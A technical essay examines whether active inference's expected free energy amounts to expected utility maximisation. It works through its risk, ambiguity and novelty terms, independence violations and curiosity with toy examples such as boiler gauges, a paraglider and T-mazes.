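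The two sums differ if the posterior is not exact. Suppose the agent is too cautious and moves its belief only to 70-30 after reading the good gauge. If it uses this posterior to calculate information gain, averaging over its predictions as before, it gets 0.252 nats instead of 0.368, and a G of 0.665. Risk and ambiguity do not depend on the posterior, so their sum is still 0.548.

A more common shortcut for longer plans is to calculate G for each time step separately and add up the results. Van Oostrum and colleagues note that modellers often do this. Suppose the agent plans to read the good gauge twice while the boiler's condition stays the same. Each reading is worth 0.368 nats on its own, so the shortcut gives a total of 0.736. But the agent starts with only 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the boiler, and the two readings together would remove 0.514 of that.

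### What risk and ambiguity reward

Risk is the pragmatic cost minus the entropy of the predicted observations. It therefore falls when the agent expects outcomes that it prefers, and also when it expects more varied outcomes.

The KL divergence adds only the entropy to expected utility, and entropy favours gambles, which is why the animal in the earlier example preferred the sunny rock to the burrow. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues write that minimising risk leads to risk-averse decisions, because it steers the agent away from outcomes that its preferences disfavour. But the penalty for those outcomes comes from ln P~, so an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities faces it too.

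Kuhn makes a related point with a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The paraglider has a 60% chance of climbing the first, which is 1 kilometre high, and a 40% chance of climbing the second, which is 1.5 kilometres high, and can't fly if the climb fails. An active inference agent is indifferent because both choices have the same G, while a risk-averse expected utility maximiser prefers the safer climb. A modeller could build the same caution into the preference distribution, but the caution would then come from the utilities, not the risk term.

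Minimising ambiguity leads an agent to places where its observations are reliable. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues compare this to the "streetlight effect", in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where it is easy to tell whether the keys are there.

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, works through a small example in which the agent's sensor has a noise variance of 1 at the starting point and 5 two units away. A reading at the start yields 0.55 nats of information, and a reading at the farther point yields 0.17. If the noise were the same everywhere, both readings would yield the same amount, so information would not affect the agent's choice.

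Low ambiguity does not guarantee information, however. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, write that when ambiguity is low, observations are uniquely informative about hidden states. A stuck gauge is a counterexample. If it reads "safe" 99% of the time whatever the boiler is doing, its ambiguity is only 0.056 nats, far below the good gauge's 0.325, and yet the agent learns nothing from it. The exact relation is

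information gain = entropy of predicted observations − ambiguity.

The stuck gauge's readings have little entropy and carry little information. When preferences are over observations, the entropy does not affect the total, because it appears in ambiguity with a plus sign and in risk with a minus sign. The sum of the two therefore includes a reward for information but none for mere predictability.

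### Preferences over states

An agent with preferences over readings will still choose the stuck gauge over the good one, because the stuck gauge nearly always gives the reading the agent prefers. G is 0.237 for the stuck gauge and 0.548 for the good one. An expected utility maximiser with utilities over readings would make the same choice. A modeller who wants the agent's preferences to be about the boiler itself can define them over states instead.

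The joint preference is then P~(o,s) = P~(s)P(o|s). The agent prefers some states to others, and its target for the observations is whatever those states normally produce. The definition now gives

G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P~(s)] + E[−ln P(o|s)]

= risk over states + ambiguity.

Suppose the agent prefers a safe boiler to an overheating one by 0.8 to 0.2. Reading a gauge does not change the boiler, so the risk is 0.223 for every gauge and the choice depends only on ambiguity. G is 0.548 for the good gauge and 0.916 for the broken one, as before, but 0.279 for the stuck one. The agent therefore chooses the stuck gauge again, and would even if it were stuck on "overheating". Risk over states does not include the entropy of the observations, so nothing offsets the low ambiguity of a predictable reading.

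Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated an agent that minimised risk over states plus ambiguity. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It was indifferent between all combinations of location and energy except those in which its energy ran out. It could tell whether a source held food only while standing on it. Anywhere else, it was equally likely to observe food or no food, whatever the source held.

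The agent settled near one food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that this location keeps both risk and ambiguity low. When they made the agent's choices more random, it explored more of the grid but starved sooner.

Standing on a source lowers the ambiguity by 0.69 nats at every step, however recently the agent last checked it, whereas information gain is smaller after a recent check. In one version of the simulation, each source keeps its condition from one step to the next with probability 0.8, so looking again one step later yields 0.50 nats of information, while looking at a source after a long absence yields 0.69. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore have some reason to visit the other source, though it might still stay put because that source is eight steps away.

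When preferences are over outcomes, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues replace risk over states with risk over outcomes, assuming the gap between them is small. The gap is largest when observations reveal least about the state. In the boiler example, a preference of 0.8 for the safe state implies a preference of 0.74 for a "safe" reading on the good gauge. Risk over readings is then 0.131, compared with 0.223 over states. On the broken gauge, the implied preference is 50-50, which matches the prediction, so risk over readings is zero and the gap is the full 0.223.

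### Can one definition yield every version?

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, tried to derive four published versions of G from a single definition:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity;
- minus information gain minus pragmatic value;
- risk over states plus ambiguity;
- expected energy minus entropy, where the energy is the average of −ln P~(o,s) and the entropy is that of the predicted states.

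One paper keeps the distribution that forecasts what will happen strictly separate from the distribution that describes what the agent wants. Some earlier papers applied Bayes' rule to a mixture of distributions, which is not valid.

If risk over observations plus ambiguity is the definition, the version with information gain follows exactly, by the steps shown earlier. Adding the average KL divergence between the forecast posterior and the target posterior gives risk over states plus ambiguity. That divergence is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on G. Expected energy minus entropy is the same bound written differently. In summary:

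risk over observations + ambiguity = −(information gain) − (pragmatic value) ≤ risk over states + ambiguity = expected energy − entropy.

To get from one side of the inequality to the other, Champion and colleagues assume that the forecast and the target share the same likelihood P(o|s), which limits the preferences an agent can have. In their example, a sensor is right with probability 0.6 in each of two states, and the agent's preferences assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two readings. No preference over states matches this preference over readings, because no mixture of the states could make the sensor give one reading more than 60% of the time. Solving the equations gives state "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

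The same limit applies to the boiler agent's preferences. With the good gauge, a preference of 0.8 for reading "safe" corresponds to a preference of 0.875 for a safe boiler. With the broken gauge, the only admissible preference over readings is 50-50. The figures in the table above still hold, because the first two versions are equal even without the shared likelihood.

Defining expected free energy as risk over states plus ambiguity avoids the problem, since any preference over states implies a legitimate one over observations. This definition also has a published justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. According to Champion and colleagues, nobody has rigorously justified the version with risk over observations. But defining it over states yields only two of the four versions. The other two become lower bounds, and an agent can reduce a lower bound without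 reducing the quantity it bounds.

Minimising an upper bound on G does not necessarily minimise G, because the two can rank plans differently. Champion and colleagues argue that it does, and so count risk over states as recovered from the other definition. Suppose, for example, that the agent again prefers a safe boiler by 0.8 to 0.2, has no preference between the gauges, and can read either the stuck gauge or one that is always right. Its preferences over readings follow from its preferences over states.

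| Nats | Perfect gauge | Stuck gauge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over states + ambiguity | 0.223 | 0.279 | Perfect gauge |
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | 0.223 | 0.056 | Stuck gauge |

Champion and colleagues leave it as an open question whether the two objectives lead to different behaviour. The gauges show that they can.

All four versions agree when each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the two distributions express the same preferences. In 2023 Friston and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for physical systems with almost no random fluctuations. Ambiguity is then zero, so the versions agree exactly when that term has no effect. Champion and colleagues also point out that existing programs work well, since they can use preferences over either states or observations. The difficulty arises for anyone who wants to use both at once, or who assumes that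 a result about one version applies to another.

State preferences are mathematically safer but not always practical. An agent that has to learn its own model may not have identified the states yet, and states learned by a neural network can be hard to interpret. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues recommend preferences over outcomes when the model is unknown or its set of states is still changing.

### Novelty

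So far the agent has known how reliable each gauge is. If it has to learn this, an observation can teach it about the gauge as well as the boiler. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues call the expected information about hidden states "salience" and the expected information about the model's parameters "novelty". Novelty lowers G:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

The agent learns P(o|s) by counting how often each observation has accompanied each state. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Novelty is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about those probabilities after and before one more observation, averaged over the states and observations it predicts.

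Suppose there is also an untested gauge, with a starting count of 1 for each reading in each context. As far as the agent knows, this gauge is as likely to be wrong as right, so without novelty its G would be 0.916, the same as the broken gauge's. The novelty of one reading is ln 2 − 0.5 = 0.193, which lowers G to 0.723. So with preferences over readings, the agent ranks the untested gauge below the good one but above the one it knows to be broken.

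Da Costa, Parr and colleagues use an approximation to novelty that, for a gauge with two readings in a known context, equals 1/(2N), where N is the total count for that context. At N = 2 it gives 0.25, which is somewhat too high, and at N = 50 it gives 0.01. Novelty runs out as the counts grow, so the agent soon loses interest in testing the gauge. Salience, however, can return whenever the boiler's condition may have changed.

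### What remains without some of the terms?

Proponents often say that expected free energy reduces to older theories when some of its terms are removed. Sajid and colleagues set out the algebra, and *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) list similar reductions.

Without preferences, only information gain remains. An agent that maximises it is doing what statisticians call optimal Bayesian design, which means choosing the experiment it expects to learn most from. This agent would read the good gauge and ignore the stuck one.

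Without ambiguity, expected free energy consists only of risk. Engineers know this objective as KL control, in which the controller chooses actions that bring the distribution of outcomes as close as possible to a desired one. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe a family of objectives with an adjustable weight on ambiguity, where a weight of 0 gives KL control and a weight of 1 gives expected free energy.

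No setting of that weight gives expected utility, because risk still contains an entropy. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) therefore sets ambiguity to zero, which reduces G to risk, and then sets the entropy to zero, which leaves only the expected log preference. The animal choosing between the rock and the burrow can see its state, so its ambiguity is already zero, but it still chooses the rock until the entropy is removed.

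What one has to delete to reach expected utility depends on the starting point:

| Version of G | Delete | What remains to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| −(information gain) − (pragmatic value) | Information gain | Expected log preference over observations |
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | Ambiguity and the entropy of predicted observations | Expected log preference over observations |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | Ambiguity and the entropy of predicted states | Expected log preference over states |

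If the agent is also learning its model, novelty has to go as well.

The first two rows give the same objective, but the third gives a different one. In the gauge example, utilities over observations and utilities over states produce different behaviour, although Sajid and colleagues expect them to produce comparable behaviour. An agent with utilities over readings chooses the stuck gauge, because it nearly always reads "safe". An agent with utilities over the boiler's condition is indifferent between all the gauges, because reading a gauge doesn't change that condition.

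Sajid and colleagues write that expected free energy reduces to expected utility over observations when information gain is zero. In some problems it is zero without the term being deleted, because no plan would teach the agent anything. Expected free energy and expected utility then rank the plans identically, as they also do if every plan would teach the agent the same amount.

But expected utility theory also applies to problems in which some plans are more informative than others. To recover expected utility in those problems, one has to delete the information term from expected free energy even though information is available. The result is a different objective, under which a different plan can score best. Almost any theory can be made a special case of another by deleting terms, just as expected utility is a special case of expected utility plus a bonus for turning left.

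## Is expected free energy an expected utility in the decision theorist's sense?

Deleting terms from expected free energy, G, can turn it into an expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a test of whether the full G is already one. An agent that ranks lotteries by G maximises expected utility only if ranking them by the expected value of some utility function over the outcomes gives the same order.

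The test is easiest to apply when the agent can see the state, so that G is just a KL divergence:

G = KL[Q(s) ‖ P~(s)] = E[−ln P~(s)] − (entropy of Q).

The expected surprise is linear in the probabilities, because each outcome contributes its probability Q(s) times a fixed number, −ln P~(s). The entropy is not linear, because each outcome contributes Q(s) times −ln Q(s), and −ln Q(s) changes with Q(s).

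### A gamble that beats the best outcome

Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, and the agent's preference distribution gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

| Option | Expected surprise | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for certain | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Bad for certain | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Good 75%, bad 25% | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Good 50%, bad 50% | 0.837 | 0.693 | 0.144 |

The agent likes the 75/25 gamble best. It even prefers a fair coin toss between the good and bad outcomes to getting the good outcome for certain. The same is true of any gamble that gives the good outcome with a probability between about 39% and 100%.

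No utility function over the two outcomes can produce this ranking. The expected utility of the 75/25 gamble is 0.75u(good) + 0.25u(bad), which is a weighted average of the two utilities and so cannot be higher than both.

Of the four axioms, the agent's preferences violate only independence. They are complete and transitive because G gives every lottery a single number, and they are continuous because G varies continuously with the probabilities, as long as no outcome has a preference probability of zero. The agent prefers good to bad, so independence requires it to prefer good for certain to a gamble with a 75% chance of good and a 25% chance of bad, but it prefers the gamble.

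If a fair coin decides between lotteries with expected utilities of 4 and 10, the combined gamble has an expected utility of 7, the average of the two. When a fair coin decides between good and bad, the average of the two values of G is 0.837, but G for the combined gamble is 0.144, which is 0.693 nats lower. In general, this difference equals the information that the outcome would give about how the coin landed.

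Violating independence is not necessarily a fault, since several respectable alternatives to expected utility give it up on purpose. Rosas and colleagues discuss one of them, Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which the agent distorts the probabilities before averaging. But the G-minimising agent turns down the good outcome for a gamble between good and bad, which Yaari's agent would never do. This choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one should not choose a lottery when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. The agent itself ranks good above bad, since it prefers good when both are certain.

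### What can a defender answer?

A defender can say that the preference distribution was meant to describe how often the agent should be in each state, not to rank outcomes. An animal that should spend three quarters of its time eating and a quarter drinking would die of thirst if it were certain to eat at every step.

But G as researchers usually compute it does not reward this kind of variety. An animal that plans to eat, eat, eat and then drink has the right proportions, but each step is certain, so its G is 3 × 0.288 + 1.386 = 2.25. An animal that draws lots at each step has a G of zero, although it has a 32% chance of not drinking at all in four steps. The entropy measures uncertainty at each step, not variety over time. For tasks without an end, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, define a version of G that averages the probabilities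 over time before taking the entropy. An animal that repeated the sequence for ever would also score zero under that version. An expected utility maximiser whose state included its hunger and thirst would also have a reason to alternate.

Kuhn describes the entropy term as an incentive to keep future options open, but the 75/25 gamble has positive entropy and leaves the agent nothing to choose later. A voucher that the agent could exchange tomorrow for either outcome would keep its options open, yet the entropy would be zero if the agent were certain to exchange it for the good outcome.

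Another defence is that the agent tolerates outcomes that fall short of the best. Gottwald and Braun suggest that a broad desired distribution may belong to a satisficer, a decision-maker who accepts any outcome that is good enough. Wei similarly interprets the preference strength β as setting how far behaviour may depart from the best available. Tolerance would explain why an agent accepts the gamble when offered it, but not why the agent would give up a sure good outcome to get it.

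Curiosity is a better explanation for choosing the gamble. When the agent can see the outcome, the gamble's entropy equals the information the agent gains by observing it. The sure thing provides no information, and the 75/25 gamble provides 0.562 nats. An agent that values information for its own sake therefore has a reason to gamble, but it then cares about something other than which outcome occurs.

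The reward for information also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.75 to a green lamp and 0.25 to a red one, and the agent can choose between three lamps. The first is always green. The second always shows the setting of a hidden switch, which has a 75% chance of being set to green. The third has no switch and flickers at random, showing green 75% of the time.

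| Lamp | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Hidden switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random flicker | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The agent prefers the lamp with the switch to the green one, and the green one to the flickering one. Yet the lamp with the switch and the flickering lamp give the same lottery over colours, so an expected utility maximiser with utilities over colours would be indifferent between them. Gottwald and Braun make the same point with a sure action and a random one. The agent's preference between the two can reverse when the observation model changes, even though the predicted observations stay the same.

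A modeller can also change the flickering lamp's score by describing the same lamp differently. If the model counts the momentary colour as part of the state, the randomness moves from the observation to the state, and G falls from 0.562 to zero. The gamble scored so well in the fully observed problem because all the randomness in such a problem is in the state.

### The paraglider

Kuhn's paraglider can attempt a 1-kilometre mountain, with a 0.6 chance of success, or a 1.5-kilometre one, with a 0.4 chance, and gets nothing if the climb fails. The average height is 0.6 kilometres either way. The entropy is also the same, 0.673 nats, because both climbs have one outcome with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4. If the preference distribution is proportional to exp(height), it gives the lower summit 0.33, the higher summit 0.55 and failure 0.12. G is 0.831 for both climbs, so the active inference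 agent is indifferent between them, and it remains indifferent if β changes.

Kuhn compares this with an expected utility maximiser whose utility is height raised to the power c:

| Utility | Lower mountain | Higher mountain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (c = 0.5), risk-averse | 0.60 | 0.49 | Lower |
| Height itself (c = 1), risk-neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |
| Height squared (c = 2), risk-loving | 0.60 | 0.90 | Higher |

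Kuhn thinks this counts against the claim that active inference subsumes expected utility, since a utility maximiser can be cautious in cases where an active inference agent cannot. Economists have applied curved utility functions to money since the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli used one to explain why nobody would pay an unlimited sum for a game with an infinite expected payout. Kuhn points out that the claim also matters for mainstream welfare economics, which aggregates over individuals who maximise expected utility, and whose idea of a good policy would be in doubt if such individuals were only an edge case.

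If the preference distribution is instead proportional to exp(√height), the active inference agent will choose the lower mountain. Kuhn considers this option but doubts that it suits the theory, because a utility function that varies between agents seems at odds with active inference's physical account of agency. This is an objection to the philosophy, though, and researchers who simulate active inference agents routinely choose the preferences by hand.

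The equal entropies also hide the real difference between the objectives. Suppose we add a hill that the paraglider is certain to climb, and keep the preference distribution proportional to exp(height). The hill has no entropy, so extra height has to make up for the missing 0.673 nats. The agent will prefer either mountain unless the hill is at least 1.27 kilometres high. It would therefore refuse a certain flight from 1.2 kilometres for a 60% chance of a flight from 1 kilometre and a 40% chance of none. No expected utility maximiser that likes height would do this, whatever its attitude to risk.

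### Does limited deliberation lead to the same objective?

Kuhn also builds a bridge between the two theories. It starts from information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory in which an agent maximises expected utility but can deliberate only so much. Deliberation takes the agent from a prior distribution P to a posterior Q, at a cost that grows with the KL divergence between them. The agent maximises

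F = E[U(s)] − (1/β) KL[Q(s|a) ‖ P(s|a)], with the expectation over Q.

The Q that maximises this is proportional to P(s|a)exp(βU(s)). Kuhn takes this Q as the agent's preference distribution, assumes that it does not depend on the action, and substitutes it back into F. Apart from a constant, the result is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred states, which is G in an MDP. Kuhn concludes from this that the two agents behave identically in an MDP.

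The conclusion rests on the assumption about the action. The best Q contains P(s|a), which generally differs from one action to another, and so does the number that normalises it. If we keep both, the KL divergence is zero at the best Q, and the supposed constant is all that remains. The value of an action is then

(1/β) ln E[exp(βU(s))], with the expectation over P(s|a).

Rosas and colleagues give this identity and show that an agent that ranks options this way makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with utility exp(βU). Such an agent satisfies independence and never picks a dominated gamble.

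Gottwald and Braun apply the limit on deliberation differently. Their agent deliberates about what to do and cannot alter how the world responds, so it values each action at its ordinary expected utility but is not certain to pick the best one. The table compares all three agents on the original gamble, with β = 1 and utilities equal to the log preferences. Higher values are better.

| Option | Active inference (−G) | Deliberation over outcomes | Deliberation over actions |
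|---|---|---|---|
| Good for certain | −0.288 | −0.288 | −0.288 |
| Good 75%, bad 25% | 0 | −0.470 | −0.562 |
| Bad for certain | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 |

Only the active inference agent prefers the gamble. The agents also differ on the paraglider problem. An agent that deliberates over outcomes values the lower mountain at 0.709 and the higher one at 0.872, so it climbs the higher one, while the active inference agent is indifferent between them.

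The derivation works if P is the same uniform distribution over outcomes for every action and Q is the distribution that outcomes will actually follow. But it then penalises predictable outcomes, including those that take no thought to bring about. It is hard to see why limited powers of deliberation should make an agent penalise a sure thing more than a coin toss.

Kuhn finds that in POMDPs the bounded agent's objective is the expected free energy G minus ambiguity, which is the expected entropy of the observations given the states. Since G is risk plus ambiguity, the agent minimises only risk.

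The resulting behaviour can differ greatly, although Kuhn's abstract calls it only "slightly different". In the boiler example, the good gauge and the broken one have the same risk, 0.223 nats, so the bounded agent is indifferent between a gauge that works and one that is no better than guessing. Its objective still rewards information, but it rewards noise equally, which cancels the good gauge's advantage.

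### Do rescaled utilities give the same choices?

Kuhn concludes the derivation by stating that the two accounts choose alike in an MDP only if the utility U is a positive affine transformation of the reward R (U = aR + b, with a > 0). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows every such transformation, but some of them change which option minimises G. In the earlier example, doubling the animal's utilities changed its choice from the rock to the burrow, which an expected utility maximiser would have chosen both before and after the doubling.

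The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for agreement on every lottery. An active inference agent always ranks highest the lottery that equals its preference distribution, so two such agents that agree on every lottery must have the same preference distribution. This requires a = 1 and leaves only b free.

### A reward that changes with the policy

For plans of several steps, Milosevic and colleagues describe each policy by the probability that the agent will be in state s and take action a at each time. In an ordinary MDP, the expected total reward is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed reward, so it is linear in them. They prove that when the agent has a fixed model of the world and plans in a closed loop, G is a linear cost minus the entropy of the predicted states at each step. G is therefore a convex function of the probabilities, and the planning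 problem is a convex MDP.

Convexity can make the best policy random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Suppose an agent has one button that produces the good outcome and another that produces the bad one. If its preferences are 0.75 for the good outcome and 0.25 for the bad, its best policy is to press the good button 75% of the time, which brings G to zero. The agent can create this gamble by randomising its own choice, even if the environment is deterministic.

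An ordinary MDP also has a value function, which gives the reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. Milosevic and colleagues explain that no such function exists for a convex MDP as a whole. The credit for reaching a state depends on how likely the agent was to reach it, and therefore on what it would have done on paths it did not take.

They do find a local substitute. For any current policy, the slope of G acts as a reward for each action. Leaving out a constant, it is the log preference for the state the action leads to, minus the log probability of that state under the current policy. These are the rewards for the two buttons:

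| Current probability of pressing good | Reward for good | Reward for bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.92 |

An agent that presses the good button 90% of the time would lower G by pressing the bad one more often. For an expected utility maximiser, the reward for each button would be the same in every row.

The local reward lets the researchers use methods from reinforcement learning. Their algorithm computes the reward under the current policy, improves the policy a little, and recomputes the reward. They prove that after K rounds, G exceeds its minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/K.

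They compared this agent with a reward-only version on a five-by-five grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The reward-only agent headed straight for the goal, while the other agent's predicted positions stayed spread over the grid. The spread follows from the preferences the researchers chose, in which the log preference falls by 0.5 with each square of distance from the goal. This gives the goal square a preference probability of 0.18, so an agent that matched these preferences exactly would be on other squares 82% of the time.

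G is not a utility over whole histories either, though the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow histories as outcomes. Milosevic and colleagues extend their proof to agents that remember everything, by counting the history as part of the state, and the problem remains a convex MDP. This is because the entropy also depends on the probabilities of events that did not happen, which a history does not record.

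### Utility that depends on beliefs

G can still be an expected utility if the agent has utilities over its own beliefs, as people can. For example, a patient may want to know a diagnosis even if no treatment exists and nothing will change as a result, because the patient values being in a certain state of knowledge.

Wei rewrites active inference in this way, as a decision problem whose states are beliefs. If the agent has belief b and takes action a, it receives the reward

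(expected log preference of the next observation) + (information gain from that observation).

The total reward of a plan is then minus its G, where G is summed over the steps of the plan. Any POMDP can be rewritten as a problem over beliefs. The reward for a belief is normally the average of the rewards for the states, weighted by their probabilities, but information gain is not such an average.

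Researchers in planning and robotics use the name ρ-POMDP for problems whose rewards depend on beliefs in more general ways. Araya-López and colleagues introduced these problems in 2010, and ρ stands for the reward. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes the reward as a part that depends on the belief, such as information gain, plus α times the expected reward of the states. Expected free energy has this form, with the preference strength β in the role of α. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) also place it in this class in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*.

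### How can both results hold?

Milosevic and colleagues find no value function, while Wei has an ordinary reward, but the two results are compatible. No fixed set of numbers attached to the states will reproduce G. However, G is a fixed function of the predicted distribution, so each situation has a fixed reward if the distribution counts as the agent's situation. In the two-button problem, pressing the good button 75% of the time leads to the distribution (0.75, 0.25), whose reward is always zero, and pressing it every time leads to (1, 0), whose reward is always −0.288. Rosas and colleagues describe the general technique. When a problem lacks the recursive structure that a value function needs, one can often restore it by including more information in the state.

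Doing this means that the axioms constrain the choice less. In Wei's version of standard active inference, the present belief and the action fully determine the next belief, because the plan doesn't take into account what the agent will observe. So there are no lotteries over beliefs, and independence, which is a condition on lotteries, rules nothing out. All the uncertainty is inside the utility function, and the expectation in "expected utility" has no effect. If the agent plans in a closed loop, future beliefs do depend on chance observations, and the expectation matters again.

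When the agent sees its state at every step, Wei's reward is −KL[P(s′|s,a) ‖ P~(s′)], which is a fixed number for each state and action. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with an ordinary value function. Pressing the good button has a reward of −0.288 and pressing the bad one has a reward of −1.386, whatever the agent's policy, so the agent always presses the good one.

Wei's agent behaves differently from the agent of Milosevic and colleagues because its reward includes only the uncertainty that remains once the agent knows its present state and action. The convex MDP counts all the uncertainty as seen from the start of the plan, including any from the agent's own random choices. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms, where it stays for another step. Wei's formula counts 0.693 nats of entropy when the agent enters the room and none at the next step, whereas the convex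 MDP counts 0.693 nats at both steps.

The fixed reward does not remove the original oddity, though. If the problem also has a button for the 75/25 gamble, that button has a reward of zero, and the agent prefers it to the button for the good outcome. The ranking now counts as expected utility maximisation only because "having pressed the gamble button" is itself assigned a higher utility than the gamble's best possible outcome.

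### Is so wide a notion of utility still informative?

If beliefs count as outcomes, almost any rule for choosing between predictions is a form of utility maximisation. For example, a utility function could assign extra utility whenever the agent's probability that the boiler is safe is exactly 0.37. Gottwald and Braun note that economists usually restrict utility functions so that an agent's choices can reveal them. They write that with a loose enough concept of utility, the differences between utility maximisation and active inference start to vanish, but the concept can then explain arbitrary behaviour.

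Even sensible belief-dependent utilities can pull in opposite directions. Wei compares information gain with the reward in active sensing, where the agent wants its next belief to have as little entropy as possible. Suppose an agent is about to read the good gauge, which is right 90% of the time:

| Belief before the reading | Information gain | Active-sensing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50-50 | 0.368 | −0.325 |
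| 90-10 | 0.146 | −0.179 |

The reward for information gain is higher when the agent starts out ignorant, whereas the reward for active sensing is higher when it is already well informed. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore keep getting reward from watching a boiler whose condition kept changing, while the same changes would keep reducing the reward of an agent doing active sensing. Both agents maximise an expected utility over beliefs, so knowing that an agent does this isn't enough to predict whether it would rather watch a changing boiler or a stable one.

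The label lets researchers apply planning methods developed for ρ-POMDPs, and it allowed Wei to compare active inference with Bayes-optimal planning on equal terms. But it doesn't settle whether G is an expected utility, because that depends on what counts as an outcome. G is an expected utility if outcomes include the agent's own beliefs, but not if they are limited to things that happen in the world.

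On the wide reading, the formula for G makes the theory testable because it fixes everything about the agent's utility except the preference distribution. Suppose someone choosing between a certain good outcome and a certain bad one picks the good one 75% of the time. They are then offered either the good outcome for certain or a gamble with a 75% chance of the good outcome and a 25% chance of the bad one. If they choose options with probability proportional to exp(−G), they should take the gamble 57% of the time. If they instead choose with probability proportional to the exponential of expected utility over the outcomes, they should take it 43% of the time.

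## Does an expected utility maximiser need a separate reward for information?

Proponents of active inference often distinguish it from expected utility theory by its treatment of curiosity. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues list sensitivity to information among the properties that expected free energy has and expected reward lacks. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that active inference subsumes expected utility maximisation and also accounts for exploration. Much of the argument rests on simulated mazes in which one agent looks for a clue and the other does not.

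### A mouse, a cue and two moves

Sajid and colleagues put a simulated mouse in the T-maze described earlier, with cheese as the reward and the cue in the lower arm. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. Finding the cheese has a utility of 6, picking the wrong arm −6, and everything else 0.

Three agents each ran for 50 trials. The agent that minimised G went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The agent that maximised information gain alone went to the cue and then ignored the cheese. The agent that maximised expected utility split its first moves evenly between visiting the cue and staying put because, in the paper's words, it "does not care about the information inferred".

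Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximiser would care about the cue. If the cheese is worth 1 and the wrong arm −1, and we ignore the 2% chance that the outcome in an arm is misleading, choosing an arm without reading the cue has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Reading the cue and then going to the arm it indicates has an expected utility of 1, so the agent should read the cue.

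Both calculations are correct, but they describe different planners. Sajid and colleagues' agents choose from ten fixed sequences of two moves, whereas the plan Kuhn has in mind is not a fixed sequence.

| Plan | Expected utility | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre, then left arm | 0 | Yes |
| Cue, then left arm | 0 | Yes |
| Cue, then right arm | 0 | Yes |
| Cue, then whichever arm it indicates | 1 | No |

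All ten sequences on the list have an expected utility of zero. The agent could use the cue, since on trials when it went there, it then headed for the left arm, where the cheese usually was. But it could not take its later use of the cue into account when choosing its first move.

The list may also explain why the agent never entered an arm on its first move, although that gamble was as good as any other option. Of the ten sequences, four begin at the cue, four begin by staying at the centre, and one begins with each of the two arms. A program that picks the first move shared by the most equally good sequences would sometimes go to the cue and sometimes stay at the centre, as this one did.

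The active inference agent chose from the same ten sequences, so it did not foresee the cheese either. It gave "cue, then left arm" the same pragmatic value as a blind guess. It went to the cue because the cue would provide 0.69 nats of information, slightly more than the 0.60 nats from entering an arm. Once there, it planned again, now knowing where the cheese was.

The simulation therefore changes the objective but not the kind of planning:

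| | Reward only | Reward plus information |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planner | Indifferent to the cue | Reads the cue |
| Closed-loop planner | Reads the cue | Reads the cue |

Sajid and colleagues compare the two open-loop planners but leave out the closed-loop planner Kuhn describes, which has reward as its only objective. That planner is also missing from the T-maze in *Sophisticated Inference*, where the only agent without a reward for information planned in an open loop.

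The name "expected utility maximiser" fits Kuhn better. Expected utility theory ranks all the options an agent has, and for a mouse that can look before it chooses, those include looking first. An agent that leaves out this option plans poorly, whatever it is trying to maximise.

### A maze with a way back

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues use a different maze, in which the agent can leave the arms. One arm pays the agent $1,000 for each step it spends there, and the other costs it $1,000 per step. The agent again has two moves, so it can switch arms if its first guess is wrong.

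| First move | Best second move | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | Anything | $0 on average | $0 |
| Read the cue | Go to the reward | $1,000 for certain | $1,000 |
| Try an arm | Stay if it pays, otherwise switch | $2,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

According to Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, the reward-maximising agent moves at random at first because every location has an expected immediate reward of zero, so it stays in the middle a quarter of the time. This is another failure of planning, since looking two steps ahead would show that staying costs the agent $1,000 on average.

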